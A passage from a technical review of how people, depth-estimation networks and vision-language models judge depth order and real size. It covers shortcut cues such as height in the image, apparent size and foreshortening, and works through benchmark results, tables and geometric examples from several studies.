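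The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. People had almost no room to improve on typical views, which could explain why they gained more on unusual ones. Shading could also help people recognise a familiar pattern when the outline is unclear, without reconstructing the object in three dimensions. Cutler and colleagues reject this alternative because ViT, one of the classifiers, scored above 97 percent on both flat and shaded pictures after further training. They conclude that shading adds no special information for recognising unusual views by image similarity.

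The further training is weak evidence for that conclusion. ViT had also reached a ceiling, at 97 percent. It had trained on the same 100 objects, so it could have learned their individual outlines. Leaving unusual views out of the training doesn't remove this problem, because an object's outline from behind, seen from far enough away, is the mirror image of its outline from the front. The 12 directions form six opposite pairs, so the network had already seen something close to a mirrored copy of most rear outlines.

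Results from another version of ViT make it even harder to infer a strategy from the pattern of scores. Cutler and colleagues retrained only its last layer, using only typical views, so the network could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones. Its accuracy dropped from typical to unusual views by 7.7 points for flat pictures and 5.4 points for shaded ones, while people's dropped by 9.6 and 1.2 points. The drop was smaller for shaded pictures in both cases, but the difference was larger for people. Either ViT already contained the kind of shape information attributed to people, or the pattern can arise without it.

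### Pictures that imitate depth

Depth illusions put cues such as shading and perspective on a flat surface. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes with paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Their test set contains 617 frames from 72 real scenes, with depth measured by a laser camera. They tested current networks, including Depth Anything V2, Marigold, Metric3D and Depth Pro, and report that illusions consistently mislead single-image methods.

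They also met the problem while making their training data. Depth Anything V2 gave completely wrong results inside the illusions, so they corrected its output using the surrounding surface. The disparity of a flat surface changes linearly across the picture, as it does on a flat road:

disparity = au + bv + c

where u and v are the column and row of a pixel. Yao and colleagues fitted a, b and c to the visible wall, floor or page around an illusion and extended the same plane across it.

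No single-image method can tell a perfect painting from a real scene unless the image shows the painting's frame or the surrounding wall, so a network that reports depth in a painting has not necessarily reasoned badly. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) tests the use of such context with a benchmark of 468 real texture illusions, which pairs a view of the full surroundings with one in which the context is altered. A network that uses the surroundings should do better when they are visible, while one that responds only to the pattern should report false depth in both views.

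### Human and network judgements of the same rooms

People also see depth in such pictures, so their errors on ordinary photographs can be compared with those of networks. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, asked people online to judge the distances, in metres, of eight points in each of 654 NYUv2 photographs. They kept the data of 742 of the 898 participants, which gave about 19 judgements per point. They compared these judgements with the output of 64 depth networks, 31 of which estimate metres directly. People's typical error was 1.26 metres, and nearly all networks trained on NYUv2 had smaller errors.

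Two observers can agree simply because both are right. Kubota and Fukiage therefore used partial correlation, which measures the agreement left after removing what the true depth explains. If r is the correlation between the average judgements of two groups, and both groups correlate with the true depth by t, it equals

(r − t²) / (1 − t²)

With r = 0.895 and t = 0.674, this gives 0.81, so people share a large part of their errors. The value between people and the networks that estimate metres was 0.19 on average and about 0.4 at best. Between pairs of those networks it was 0.42, so the networks err much more like one another than like people.

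To separate different kinds of error, Kubota and Fukiage fitted each photograph's judgements with

judged depth ≈ a_z Z^γ + a_x p_x + a_y p_y + b

where Z is the true depth and p_x and p_y give the point's position in the picture, from −1 to 1. The exponent γ, the same for all photographs, measures compression if it is below 1. The other values describe each photograph's scale (a_z), sideways shear (a_x), vertical shear (a_y) and overall shift (b). Shear means that judged depth tilts across the picture, for example when everything on the left seems too near. Whatever the formula cannot fit is the residual.

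People compressed depth strongly, with γ = 0.54. In a simpler fit without shear, people judged a point 2 metres away to be 2.6 metres away on average, and a point 8 metres away to be 6.5 metres away. Most networks also compressed depth, but less. The sideways shear averaged close to zero for both people and networks, although people agreed on its direction in particular photographs. The average shift was positive for people and negative for most networks.

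The vertical shear is the most direct evidence about shortcuts. At the same true depth, people judged a point at the bottom of the picture to be more than four metres closer than one at the top, so they seem to have relied on height in the image even where it was misleading. Most networks showed the same bias much more weakly, and some trained on KITTI showed the reverse. The exact size of the human effect is uncertain, because Kubota and Fukiage fitted four values to only eight points per photograph.

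People put 25.4 percent of pairs of points in the wrong order. After the formula accounted for shear and the other distortions, only 3.5 percent of pairs remained unexplained, fewer than for any of the 31 networks. This comparison favored people, because each human figure was an average over about nine people, which cancels out individual mistakes. The remaining order errors of people and networks coincided barely more often than expected by chance.

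### Shared errors and shared strategies

The more accurate a network was, the more its residuals and its distortions from photograph to photograph resembled people's. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that people and networks may have learned similar ways of resolving ambiguous pictures. But different methods can also produce similar errors. For example, compression, like the partial corrections for pitch and zoom, could come from a pull towards typical distances. Some common training objectives can add to compression by giving less weight to errors at long range.

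The results also suggest that the pictures affect how closely network errors resemble human ones. Among networks with the same architecture, those trained only on NYUv2 made more human-like errors than those trained only on KITTI, whereas changing the architecture made little difference. People and networks both made large errors on mirrors, windows and ceilings, where any observer has little reliable evidence of depth. Errors in the depth sensor could further increase the overlap. If the sensor measured a window wrongly, people and networks that judged it correctly would appear to share an error.

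Kubota and Fukiage propose a more direct test. A program searches for scene layouts, textures and camera settings that distort a network's estimates in a particular way, and people then judge the same scenes. If changing one cue shifted the network's estimates and people's judgements by similar amounts, this would be better evidence of a shared strategy than matching errors on unaltered photographs.

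## Which object do vision-language models call closer when size or height in the image misleads?

Many vision-language models misjudge which of two objects is closer when the closer one is higher in the picture or looks smaller. Open models of up to about 40 billion parameters often make this mistake, especially in artificial scenes where objects hang in the air. The commercial models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely get the depth order wrong in photographs, but most of their errors are on pictures where height misleads.

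### Benchmark pictures where height misleads

Such pictures are scarce in the usual benchmarks. Min and colleagues found that the farther object is lower in the image in 10.8 percent of CV-Bench's depth questions and higher in 60.5 percent. In the rest, the objects' centres differ vertically by less than 5 percent of the image height. The share of questions in which the farther object is lower is nearly the same in EmbSpatial-Bench. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models without further training.

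| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, farther object higher | EmbSpatial-Bench, farther object lower | CV-Bench, farther object higher | CV-Bench, farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

All four models do worse when height misleads, but the size of the drop depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B loses 31.6 points on EmbSpatial-Bench but only 7.3 on CV-Bench, where it got 59 of the 65 misleading questions right. The depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench have four answer options, so a score of 41.7 percent is well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

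Min and colleagues compare the heights of the objects' centres in the image, although the point where an object meets the ground is what indicates its distance. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.6 metres above the floor. A person 1.8 metres tall stands 3 metres away, and a box 0.4 metres tall sits 5 metres away. The person's feet are 384 pixels below the horizon and the bottom of the box is 230 pixels below it, which gives the right order. But the person's centre is only 168 pixels below the horizon and the box's centre is 202 pixels below it, so the box seems closer when centres are compared. Min and colleagues would count this pair as misleading, even though a model could get it right by comparing the lower edges.

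Dan uses the bottom edge of each object's box, which is usually nearer to where the object touches the ground. The next table gives the results on the 600 CV-Bench depth photographs, with each shortcut gap in percentage points and its 95 percent interval.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap for the lower box | Gap for the larger box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% | 10 (4 to 17) | 0 (−2 to 3) |
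| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 18 (10 to 27) | 1 (−2 to 5) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7% | 22 (13 to 31) | 3 (−0.3 to 7) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.8% | 6 (0.1 to 13) | 3 (−0.5 to 6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 7 (0.4 to 14) | −1 (−5 to 3) |

The 88 photographs in which the farther object has the lower box make up 15 percent of the set but account for 60 to 82 percent of the commercial models' errors. The gaps and overall scores imply that Opus 5.5 got about 90 percent of these photographs right, GPT-5.5 about 80 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash about 77 percent. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, got about 91 percent right, so the commercial models have no clear advantage on them.

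Dan did not adjust for the difficulty of these photographs and therefore treats the gaps as an upper limit on the influence of height. The correlations also suggest a modest effect, since the commercial models' answers correlate with the lower-box cue at 0.73 to 0.75, only slightly above the 0.71 for the true answers.

The models rely more on distance in the image when asked which of two objects is closer to a third. In 80.2 percent of another 600 CV-Bench photographs, the right answer is the object fewer pixels from the third. In the other 119, accuracy is lower by 19 points for Opus 5.5, 28 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 48 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's answers have a correlation of 0.79 with pixel distance, compared with 0.60 for the true answers. Pixel distance leaves out separation in depth, so two objects along nearly the same line of sight look close together however far apart they are.

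Changing a model's internal signals gives some further evidence that height in the picture affects its answers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's use of height on CV-Bench depends on the signal that marks each image patch's row, though this did not hold on EmbSpatial-Bench.

### Moving objects up and down at a fixed distance

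In the rendered corridor described earlier, from Min and colleagues' SpatialTunnel benchmark, an object's height in the image can change while its distance stays the same. The corridor is 2 metres wide and 2 metres high, with the camera on its centre line. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a point on the floor appears 180 pixels below the image centre at 4 metres and 90 pixels below it at 8 metres. A point on the ceiling at either distance appears the same number of pixels above the centre. The farther of two objects is therefore higher in the image if both are on the floor and lower if both are on the ceiling.

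The objects are cubes and spheres of varying colour and size. Min and colleagues rendered 12 versions of each of the 256 arrangements and asked four yes-or-no questions about each picture. The correct answer was "yes" to two of the questions and "no" to the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 51.0 | 41.9 |
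| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 93.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B does much worse than guessing when height misleads, which random errors cannot explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better when height misleads than when it does not. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering raised its overall accuracy from 61.3 to 95.3 percent and halved the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image, so its errors in the default setting, without reasoning, do not show the limit of what it can get from the picture.

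The size of the gap also depends on the scoring method. In their main analysis, Min and colleagues score each model by the probability it assigns to the right answer rather than by its final choice. By that measure, Molmo-7B's gap is only 7.8 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's is 41.6. The effect has the same direction under both methods, but the ranking of the models is less certain.

High accuracy in the tunnel does not establish that a model uses three-dimensional geometry either. As an object moves away along any wall, it approaches the centre of the picture, so a model could do well by calling whichever object is nearer the centre farther away, without estimating any distances.

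Zou and Marttinen tested eleven open models on pairs of objects in photographs and on objects floating in a rendered room, with 500 rendered scenes per condition. The table gives the percentage accuracy of nine of the models. In the columns headed "both right", the closer object is both larger and lower.

| Model | Rendered, both right | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, both right | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, height misleads |
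|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.4 | 54.8 | 34.8 | 88.2 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 97.6 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 44.2 | 23.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
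| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 | 43.2 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

When height misleads in the rendered scenes, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B picks the lower object almost every time. Qwen3-VL-8B also does worse than guessing, but only slightly. Misleading height lowers accuracy more than misleading size does in eight of the eleven models, all except Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma-4-31B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B.

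In the graded tests, the models became steadily more likely to call the farther object closer as Zou and Marttinen lowered or enlarged it, so these errors are not limited to extreme arrangements.

The drops are smaller in photographs, where the conflicts are milder and other cues can help. Height misleads in only 144 of the photograph pairs, so each score on those pairs is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Gemma-4-12B is the only model in the table that scores clearly below 50 percent on them.

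### Floating objects and pedestals

Qwen3-VL-8B's results vary widely with the choice of scene. It scored 42.8 percent on floating objects with misleading height, but 89.4 percent when Zou and Marttinen tested it on a mixture of SpatialTunnel pictures, and Dan found a gap of only 7 points on CV-Bench. The SpatialTunnel mixture includes pictures in which the cues are right, but a model that simply treated higher objects as farther would still score below 89.4 percent.

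Floating objects would also mislead an observer that used the camera height and the horizon correctly but assumed that everything rests on the floor. Suppose the lowest point of a ball hangs 1 metre above the floor, 4 metres from a camera that is 1.6 metres up. With a focal length of 720 pixels, that point appears 720 × 0.6 / 4 = 108 pixels below the horizon. Assuming the ball rests on the floor, the observer would use the position formula to calculate a distance of 720 × 1.6 / 108, or about 10.7 metres. It would therefore call the hanging ball farther than a second ball on the floor 6 metres away.

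This error would still come from a shortcut, because the observer doesn't check whether the ball touches the floor. That shortcut differs from comparing how high the objects are in the picture, but the rendered scenes with conflicting cues cannot distinguish the two. Haze and lighting show the true depth order in these rooms, and readings of the models' internal states confirm that this information reaches at least some of them.

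If the ball stands on a pedestal instead, the bottom of the pedestal is 288 pixels below the horizon, and the position formula gives the correct 4 metres. The ball is still higher in the picture than the second ball, whose lowest point is 192 pixels below the horizon. Dan asked the commercial models 16 questions about scenes of this kind, in which the closer object was higher. Two models answered all 16 correctly, and the third answered 15 correctly.

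The three models' perfect scores are strong evidence that they do not simply call the higher object farther, since a model that always followed height would have got all 16 questions wrong. With so few questions, however, their true accuracy could be as low as 79 percent, so height could still occasionally influence their answers. Dan suggests that the errors on CV-Bench come from photographs where it is hard to see what the two objects are standing on.

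The pedestal result therefore narrows the claim of a height shortcut but does not refute it. It does not apply to the open models that failed with floating objects, because the commercial models were not given that test. It also does not show that the commercial models recover the scene in three dimensions. They could get the order right on level ground by comparing the bottom of the pedestal with the bottom of the other object and calling the one lower in the image closer.

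### Why studies disagree about apparent size

Zou and Marttinen found that apparent size misleads vision-language models, while Dan found no reliable effect. The difference could come from the objects' height in the image. In Dan's main rendered scenes, the lower object is the closer one in all 480 depth-order questions, so a model can use height and ignore size. The lower box is also the correct answer in most of the CV-Bench photographs. Zou and Marttinen remove this cue in their size-conflict images by putting both objects at nearly the same height, and size then has more influence.

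A model that used only height would have to guess when the heights are equal, so it would score 100 percent when both cues are right, 50 percent when size misleads and 0 percent when height misleads. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B comes close to this pattern, with 98.6, 42.0 and 7.4 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B's 50.2 percent under misleading size therefore does not prove that it follows size. Scores such as Qwen3-VL-32B's 34.6 percent and Gemma-4-31B's 32.6 percent are better evidence of following size, because guessing on 500 scenes cannot explain scores so far below 50 percent.

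Min and colleagues varied size separately in a version of SpatialTunnel. They kept the distances fixed and enlarged the farther object while shrinking the nearer one, so that the farther object went from a third of the nearer one's size to three times its size. Over that range, the average probability of a correct answer fell from 60.9 to 55.3 percent for Molmo-7B and from 53.0 to 48.7 percent for NVILA-Lite-2B. It stayed near 51 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All three models were so close to guessing that a misleading cue could hardly make them worse. After further training on spatial data, Molmo-7B was much more accurate, and its gap between the two size extremes grew to 24.6 points.

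The studies also measure size differently. Zou and Marttinen count the pixels that each object covers and, for their size conflicts, use only photographs in which the two objects' counts clearly differ. On CV-Bench, Dan uses the area of the box around each object and includes every pair, however similar in size. A floor lamp with a wide shade and a thin stem can have a large box but cover few pixels, so which object counts as larger may depend on the measure. Including pairs of nearly equal size also makes any effect of size harder to detect.

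In ordinary photographs, height in the image indicates which object is closer more reliably than size does. Zou and Marttinen found that height was right 76.3 percent of the time and size 58.1 percent, or odds of about 3.2 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. If the cues were independent, an observer with no other information should follow height whenever the two disagreed, and would be right about 70 percent of the time. This is consistent with height's stronger effect on most of the models, but Zou and Marttinen note that it does not establish the cause.

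### When the wording matters more than the picture

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is phrased. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested this in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), using the scenes described earlier, in which one of five similar objects is at a different distance from the rest. The question was whether that object is closer or farther than the others. They varied the question's wording, the order of the two answer options and how the question identified the object, from "the salient object" to an object marked with a red circle. They used about 37,000 pictures and 147,000 picture-question pairs.

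Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models scored between 47 and 56 percent, and none did reliably better than guessing. Marking the object with a red circle did not solve the problem, so confusion about which object the question meant was not the only cause. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them solved examples, did not significantly improve their results. The depth network Depth Anything V2 did better on the same pictures when the researchers compared its median depths for the objects.

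To compare the influence of picture and wording, Liu and colleagues grouped the answers by one factor at a time, such as the depth cue or the phrasing, and measured how much the group averages differed. They found that language strongly influenced all twelve models, whereas a model that relied on the picture would give similar results for different phrasings of the same question. They removed the "not sure" option because the models almost always chose it in preliminary tests, so some of the answers are forced guesses.

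These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models follow height, because a model that followed height would have answered correctly in the views Liu and colleagues took from a raised camera. Most of the models they tested are older than those in the other studies, and comparing one object with four others may be harder than choosing between two. A model's preference for one answer could also hide its use of a cue. If half of the odd-one-out objects are closer, a model that always answers "farther" scores 50 percent whatever the picture contains.

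The other studies balance the answers or randomise their order, which keeps such a preference from creating a false shortcut gap, but the preference can still hide a real one. For example, one retrained version of Molmo-7B scored exactly 50.0 percent in SpatialTunnel both when height pointed to the right answer and when it misled. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get the same scores, so the gap of zero does not show that this version judges depth well.

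Telling a model to ignore these cues does not necessarily help either. When Zou and Marttinen told Qwen3-VL-8B not to rely on size or height in the image, its accuracy on the rendered scenes with misleading height fell from 42.8 to 36.0 percent.

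## Can vision-language models compare real sizes across different distances?

Current vision-language models often misjudge real sizes when objects are at different distances, even though the best models rarely get depth order wrong. The clearest evidence comes from questions about whether an object would fit through a gap. When the picture is misleading, Claude Opus 5.5 answers 68 percent of these questions correctly, Gemini 3.6 Flash 50 percent and GPT-5.5 33 percent, all at low reasoning effort.

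Size constancy is the ability to judge an object's real size correctly although its apparent size changes with distance. By the projection formula, an object W metres wide at distance Z spans w = fW/Z pixels. For two objects A and B in the same picture, dividing one formula by the other removes the focal length:

W_A / W_B = (w_A / w_B) × (Z_A / Z_B)

To compare the real widths of two objects, a model often needs the ratio of their distances, not only their depth order. Suppose A spans 100 pixels and B, which is farther away, spans 60. B is 90 percent as wide as A if it is 1.5 times as far away, but 120 percent as wide if it is twice as far away.

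On flat ground, the missing ratio can be calculated from the horizon. Hoiem and colleagues' relation holds for widths as well as heights, so an object's width in camera heights is w/(y − y_h). If A meets the ground 200 pixels below the horizon and B meets it 100 pixels below, A is 100/200 = 0.5 camera heights wide and B is 60/100 = 0.6.

### Size constancy or familiar size?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on colour, shape and size constancy with 236 experiments, mostly based on photographs and videos. The average accuracy was 58 percent for size constancy and 72 percent for shape constancy, which includes recognising that a plate seen at an angle is still round. Size constancy also had the strongest link to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. The line that best fits the results is

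accuracy = 0.446 + 0.130 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

This line predicts a score of 56 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 69 percent for one with 70 billion. The number of parameters accounts for 31 percent of the variation in scores between models. Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on more data, so the line does not show that adding parameters alone would improve size constancy.

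Photographs of everyday objects are also a weak test because a model can answer that a distant car is as large as a near one by relying on the usual size of cars, without using their distances. Sun and colleagues similarly ask whether the models have genuine constancy or only reproduce regularities in their training data. The same doubt applies to *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of realistic scenes that includes 252 multiple-choice questions on size and scale. GPT-5-mini answered 45 percent of them correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 54 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These scores show that the questions are hard for the models, but not which cues caused the errors.

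Familiar size is very effective when the task is to estimate a length in centimetres. For *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) photographed 70 cluttered scenes, measured objects in them with a tape and asked 331 questions such as how tall a microwave is. ChatGPT 5.5 received only the text of the questions and came within 10 percent of the measured length on 36.9 percent of them. None of the 12 open vision-language models did as well with the photographs. The best two, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each reached 30.8 percent, and the one person who took the test reached 39.3 percent.

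The photographs still helped these two models, which scored 20.8 and 24.8 percent from the text alone. The kind of object in view was especially important. Meivar and colleagues covered everything except one object with grey, and sometimes the visible object was not the one in the question. Showing the wrong object lowered accuracy reliably in 8 of the 12 models, including by 20.3 points in Qwen3-VL-235B.

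To test the effect of apparent size, they enlarged the visible object by a factor of 1.4 or shrank it to 0.6 of its original size. If a model inferred real size directly from apparent size and judged a bottle to be 20 centimetres tall at its original size, it would estimate 28 centimetres for the enlarged bottle and 12 for the shrunken one, a ratio of 2.33. No model came close to this ratio. Enlarging the object did not change the median estimate in any of the 12 models, and shrinking it did not change the median in 8 of them.

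The remaining four made smaller estimates for the shrunken object. Gemma3-4B's median estimate fell to 80 percent of its original value and LLaVA-OneVision's to 83 percent, whereas direct reading would give 60 percent. Meivar and colleagues count only these two as following apparent size. LLaVA-v1.6's median also fell to 80 percent, but its estimates shrank on only 54 percent of the questions, just below the 55 percent required to count. InternVL3.5-241B's median fell only to 95 percent. Apparent size thus influences a few models, though much less than direct reading predicts.

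Stable estimates are correct here, because enlarging a picture of a bottle doesn't make the bottle taller. But the grey background removes the ground, the horizon and all neighbouring objects, so stable estimates are not evidence of geometric inference. A model would pass if it recognised a bottle and gave the usual height of bottles. A stricter test would keep the scene and move the object to a different distance within it.

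Meivar and colleagues also bent the straight lines in the full photographs, as a distorting lens would, to test whether the models use perspective. Eight models showed no reliable change in accuracy, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B became less accurate with both directions of bending. They conclude that the models largely ignore the geometry of the scene. But the distortion was mild and left most other evidence of size intact, so a model could use perspective and still be just as accurate. Fine-tuning three of the models on measured objects raised their accuracy without making them more sensitive to apparent size or perspective.

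### Would the object fit through the gap?

Dan's benchmark, CueClash, removes familiar size as a cue by making each object's size independent of its shape. Each picture shows four to eight cubes, balls, cylinders and cones on a grey plane, each a different colour. The true-or-false statements about them use five relations, and for each relation the cue in the last column gives the right answer on exactly half of the statements.

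| Relation | The statement is true if | Picture cue |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | A's centre is nearer the camera than B's | A covers more pixels than B |
| Taller | A's real height is greater than B's | A spans more pixels vertically |
| Touching | The surfaces of A and B meet | Their visible parts are within 3 pixels of each other |
| Between | C is almost on the straight line from A to B on the ground | The centres of their visible parts almost line up |
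| Fits | The space between B and C is at least as wide as A | The space spans at least as many pixels as A |

"Taller" and "fits" statements require comparing real sizes. The cue-wrong items for "touching" and "between" are also harder for other reasons, so their results are weaker evidence about size. Dan leaves out close cases, and in every "fits" statement the space is either at least 1.2 times or at most 0.8 times as wide as the object.

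Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all wrongly answered that a pink cube in one picture would not fit between a purple cylinder and an orange ball. The cube spans 132 pixels and the gap 60, so the cube looks more than twice as wide as the gap. In the three-dimensional scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. One unit of width takes up about 118 pixels at the cube but only 32 at the gap, because the gap is farther away and lies at a slant to the camera.

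Dan made three sets of 600 statements and ran most of the comparisons on the medium set, which has 120 statements for each relation. On that set, the shortcut gap for "fits" was 32 points for Opus 5.5, 65 for GPT-5.5 and 45 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, each give or take about 15 points. All three models got at least 95 percent of the cue-right items correct, so nearly all of their errors were on the cue-wrong items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. GPT-5.5 got 33 percent of the cue-wrong items correct, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

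To check whether the cue-wrong items were simply harder, Dan adjusted the results for how close each case was, how much of the objects was hidden, how many pixels they covered, how crowded the scene was and how high the camera was. The adjustment also covered the special arrangements needed to produce misleading pictures. The "fits" gaps shrank to 24, 56 and 29 points, with every interval still above zero, so these kinds of difficulty explain only a small part of the effect.

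"Taller" is a simpler test of size constancy because it doesn't involve the width of a slanted space. On the medium set, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each had a gap of about 17 points. Opus 5.5's gap was between −3 and 7 points on every set, so it seems to allow for distance when it compares heights. On the hard set, where the horizon is almost always in view, the gaps fell to 13 points for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This drop is consistent with the two models using the horizon, but the hard set also has lower cameras, more hidden objects and no shadows.

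High reasoning effort reduced the "fits" gaps by 15 to 22 points. Opus 5.5's gap fell from 32 to 10 points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the cue-wrong items rose from 33 to 57 percent. The change for Gemini 3.6 Flash could be due to chance, because its interval just reaches zero. Part of the failure at low effort therefore depends on how much a model reasons before answering, and a score from one effort setting is a poor measure of the best it can do.

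### Supplying the missing measurements

A model could answer the cube question wrongly because it misjudged the picture or because it did not know how to compare a gap with an object. To find out which, Dan gave the models exact measurements, which left them less to work out themselves. Pixel measurements give each object's location in the picture, the number of pixels it covers and where it meets the ground. Camera depths add each object's distance along the camera's viewing direction. Ground coordinates give the objects' positions and sizes in the scene itself.

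A simple program also applied the benchmark's rules to the same text the models received. Its accuracy indicates how far the answer can be worked out from the text alone. The table gives that accuracy and the models' shortcut gaps in points, for "fits" on the medium set at low effort.

| Input | Program's accuracy | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | – | 32 | 65 | 45 |
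| Picture and pixel measurements | 65% | 15 | 68 | 42 |
| Pixel measurements, no picture | 65% | −3 | 42 | 18 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and camera depths | 97% | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Ground coordinates, no picture | 100% | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ground coordinates and definitions, no picture | 100% | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The gap disappears when the prompt gives ground coordinates. When the prompt also defined each relation exactly, the models answered 99.0 to 100 percent of all statements correctly across the five relations. The models can therefore compare sizes once they have them, so the errors must arise earlier, when the models work out the scene from the picture.

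A scale map of the scene from above, shown beside the original picture, is almost as effective. Over all five relations, it reduced the gap from 21 to 4 points for Opus 5.5, from 35 to 5 for GPT-5.5 and from 25 to 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The map is itself a picture, so the models can read positions and widths from an image when the image doesn't distort them.

Camera depths made the largest difference for GPT-5.5. Its gap stayed at 68 points with pixel measurements and fell to 17 when the distances were added, as one would expect if it estimates distances too inaccurately to rescale the widths. Over all five relations, its gap fell by 19 points when the distances were given as text beside the picture, but by only 5 when they were given as a colour-coded second picture, so it seems to get little from depths it must read off an image. The other two models did not clearly show this pattern.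 Opus 5.5's gap fell by 3 points with the text and 8 with the second picture, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell by 7 and 4.

Opus 5.5 improved most from the pixel measurements, although it can make them itself. When Dan asked it only to mark the objects, its boxes matched the true ones almost perfectly. But giving it a zoom tool and a programming environment, which it used on half of the items, reduced its gap over all relations by just 5 points. It may not normally measure the picture before answering, or it may measure correctly and then fail to convert the result into real sizes.

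All three models had a smaller gap when given the same pixel measurements without the picture than with it, so the misleading picture may partly override the text. Opus 5.5's gap without the picture was −3 points, but it could still have made many errors, because pixel measurements alone leave many "fits" answers uncertain.

Dan also ran this kind of test on Nova 2 Pro, Pixtral Large, Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. None got more than 68 percent of the statements right, even with ground coordinates. These models have trouble with the relations, so we can't tell from their errors on the pictures whether they also lack size constancy.

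### Errors of distance and errors of slant

To recover the width of a gap from a picture, an observer must correct for distance, which is called size scaling, and for foreshortening, the narrowing of anything that lies at a slant to the line of sight. If the gap beside the pink cube were twice as far away as the cube, size scaling would raise the gap's width from 60 pixels to 120, still less than the cube's 132. An observer who corrected only for distance would wrongly conclude that the cube doesn't fit.

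Foreshortening on the ground depends on the camera's height. When the line of sight meets the ground at an angle e, a short stretch running directly away from the camera spans about sin e times as many pixels as an equal stretch running across the view. This ratio is 0.57 at 35 degrees, typical of the medium set, and 0.26 at 15 degrees, typical of the hard set.

The "fits" items where the cue gives the wrong answer come in two kinds, which separate the correction for distance from the correction for foreshortening fairly well. In one, the object is too wide for the gap but looks narrower because it is farther away, so scaling for distance is usually enough. In the other, the object fits but looks too wide, usually because the gap runs along the line of sight. Dan wrote a program that scales every width by its offset below the horizon and ignores foreshortening. The table gives the percentages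 correct in the easy, medium and hard sets, each based on 30 items.

| Observer | Too wide but looks narrow: easy, medium, hard | Fits but looks too wide: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Program with size scaling only | 97, 93, 87 | 17, 3, 7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 80, 83, 87 | 73, 53, 50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63, 43, 33 | 70, 57, 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50, 47, 47 | 27, 20, 10 |

An observer that compared only pixels would score 0 everywhere in this table. Opus 5.5 nearly matches the program on the items that need size scaling and far outperforms it on the foreshortened ones. The model evidently makes some allowance for both distance and slant. Most of its remaining errors are on slanted gaps.

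GPT-5.5 gets about half of the size-scaling items right, while the program gets at least 87 percent, so GPT-5.5 often fails to allow for distance. It does even worse when the gap is slanted. Gemini 3.6 Flash does better on the foreshortened items than on those that need only size scaling, the opposite of the program's pattern. This would be odd for an observer that corrected for distance first and then for slant. With 30 items per cell, differences of about 15 points could be due to chance, but in most sets the program leads the two weaker models by much more than that on the size-scaling items.

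### The maps the models draw

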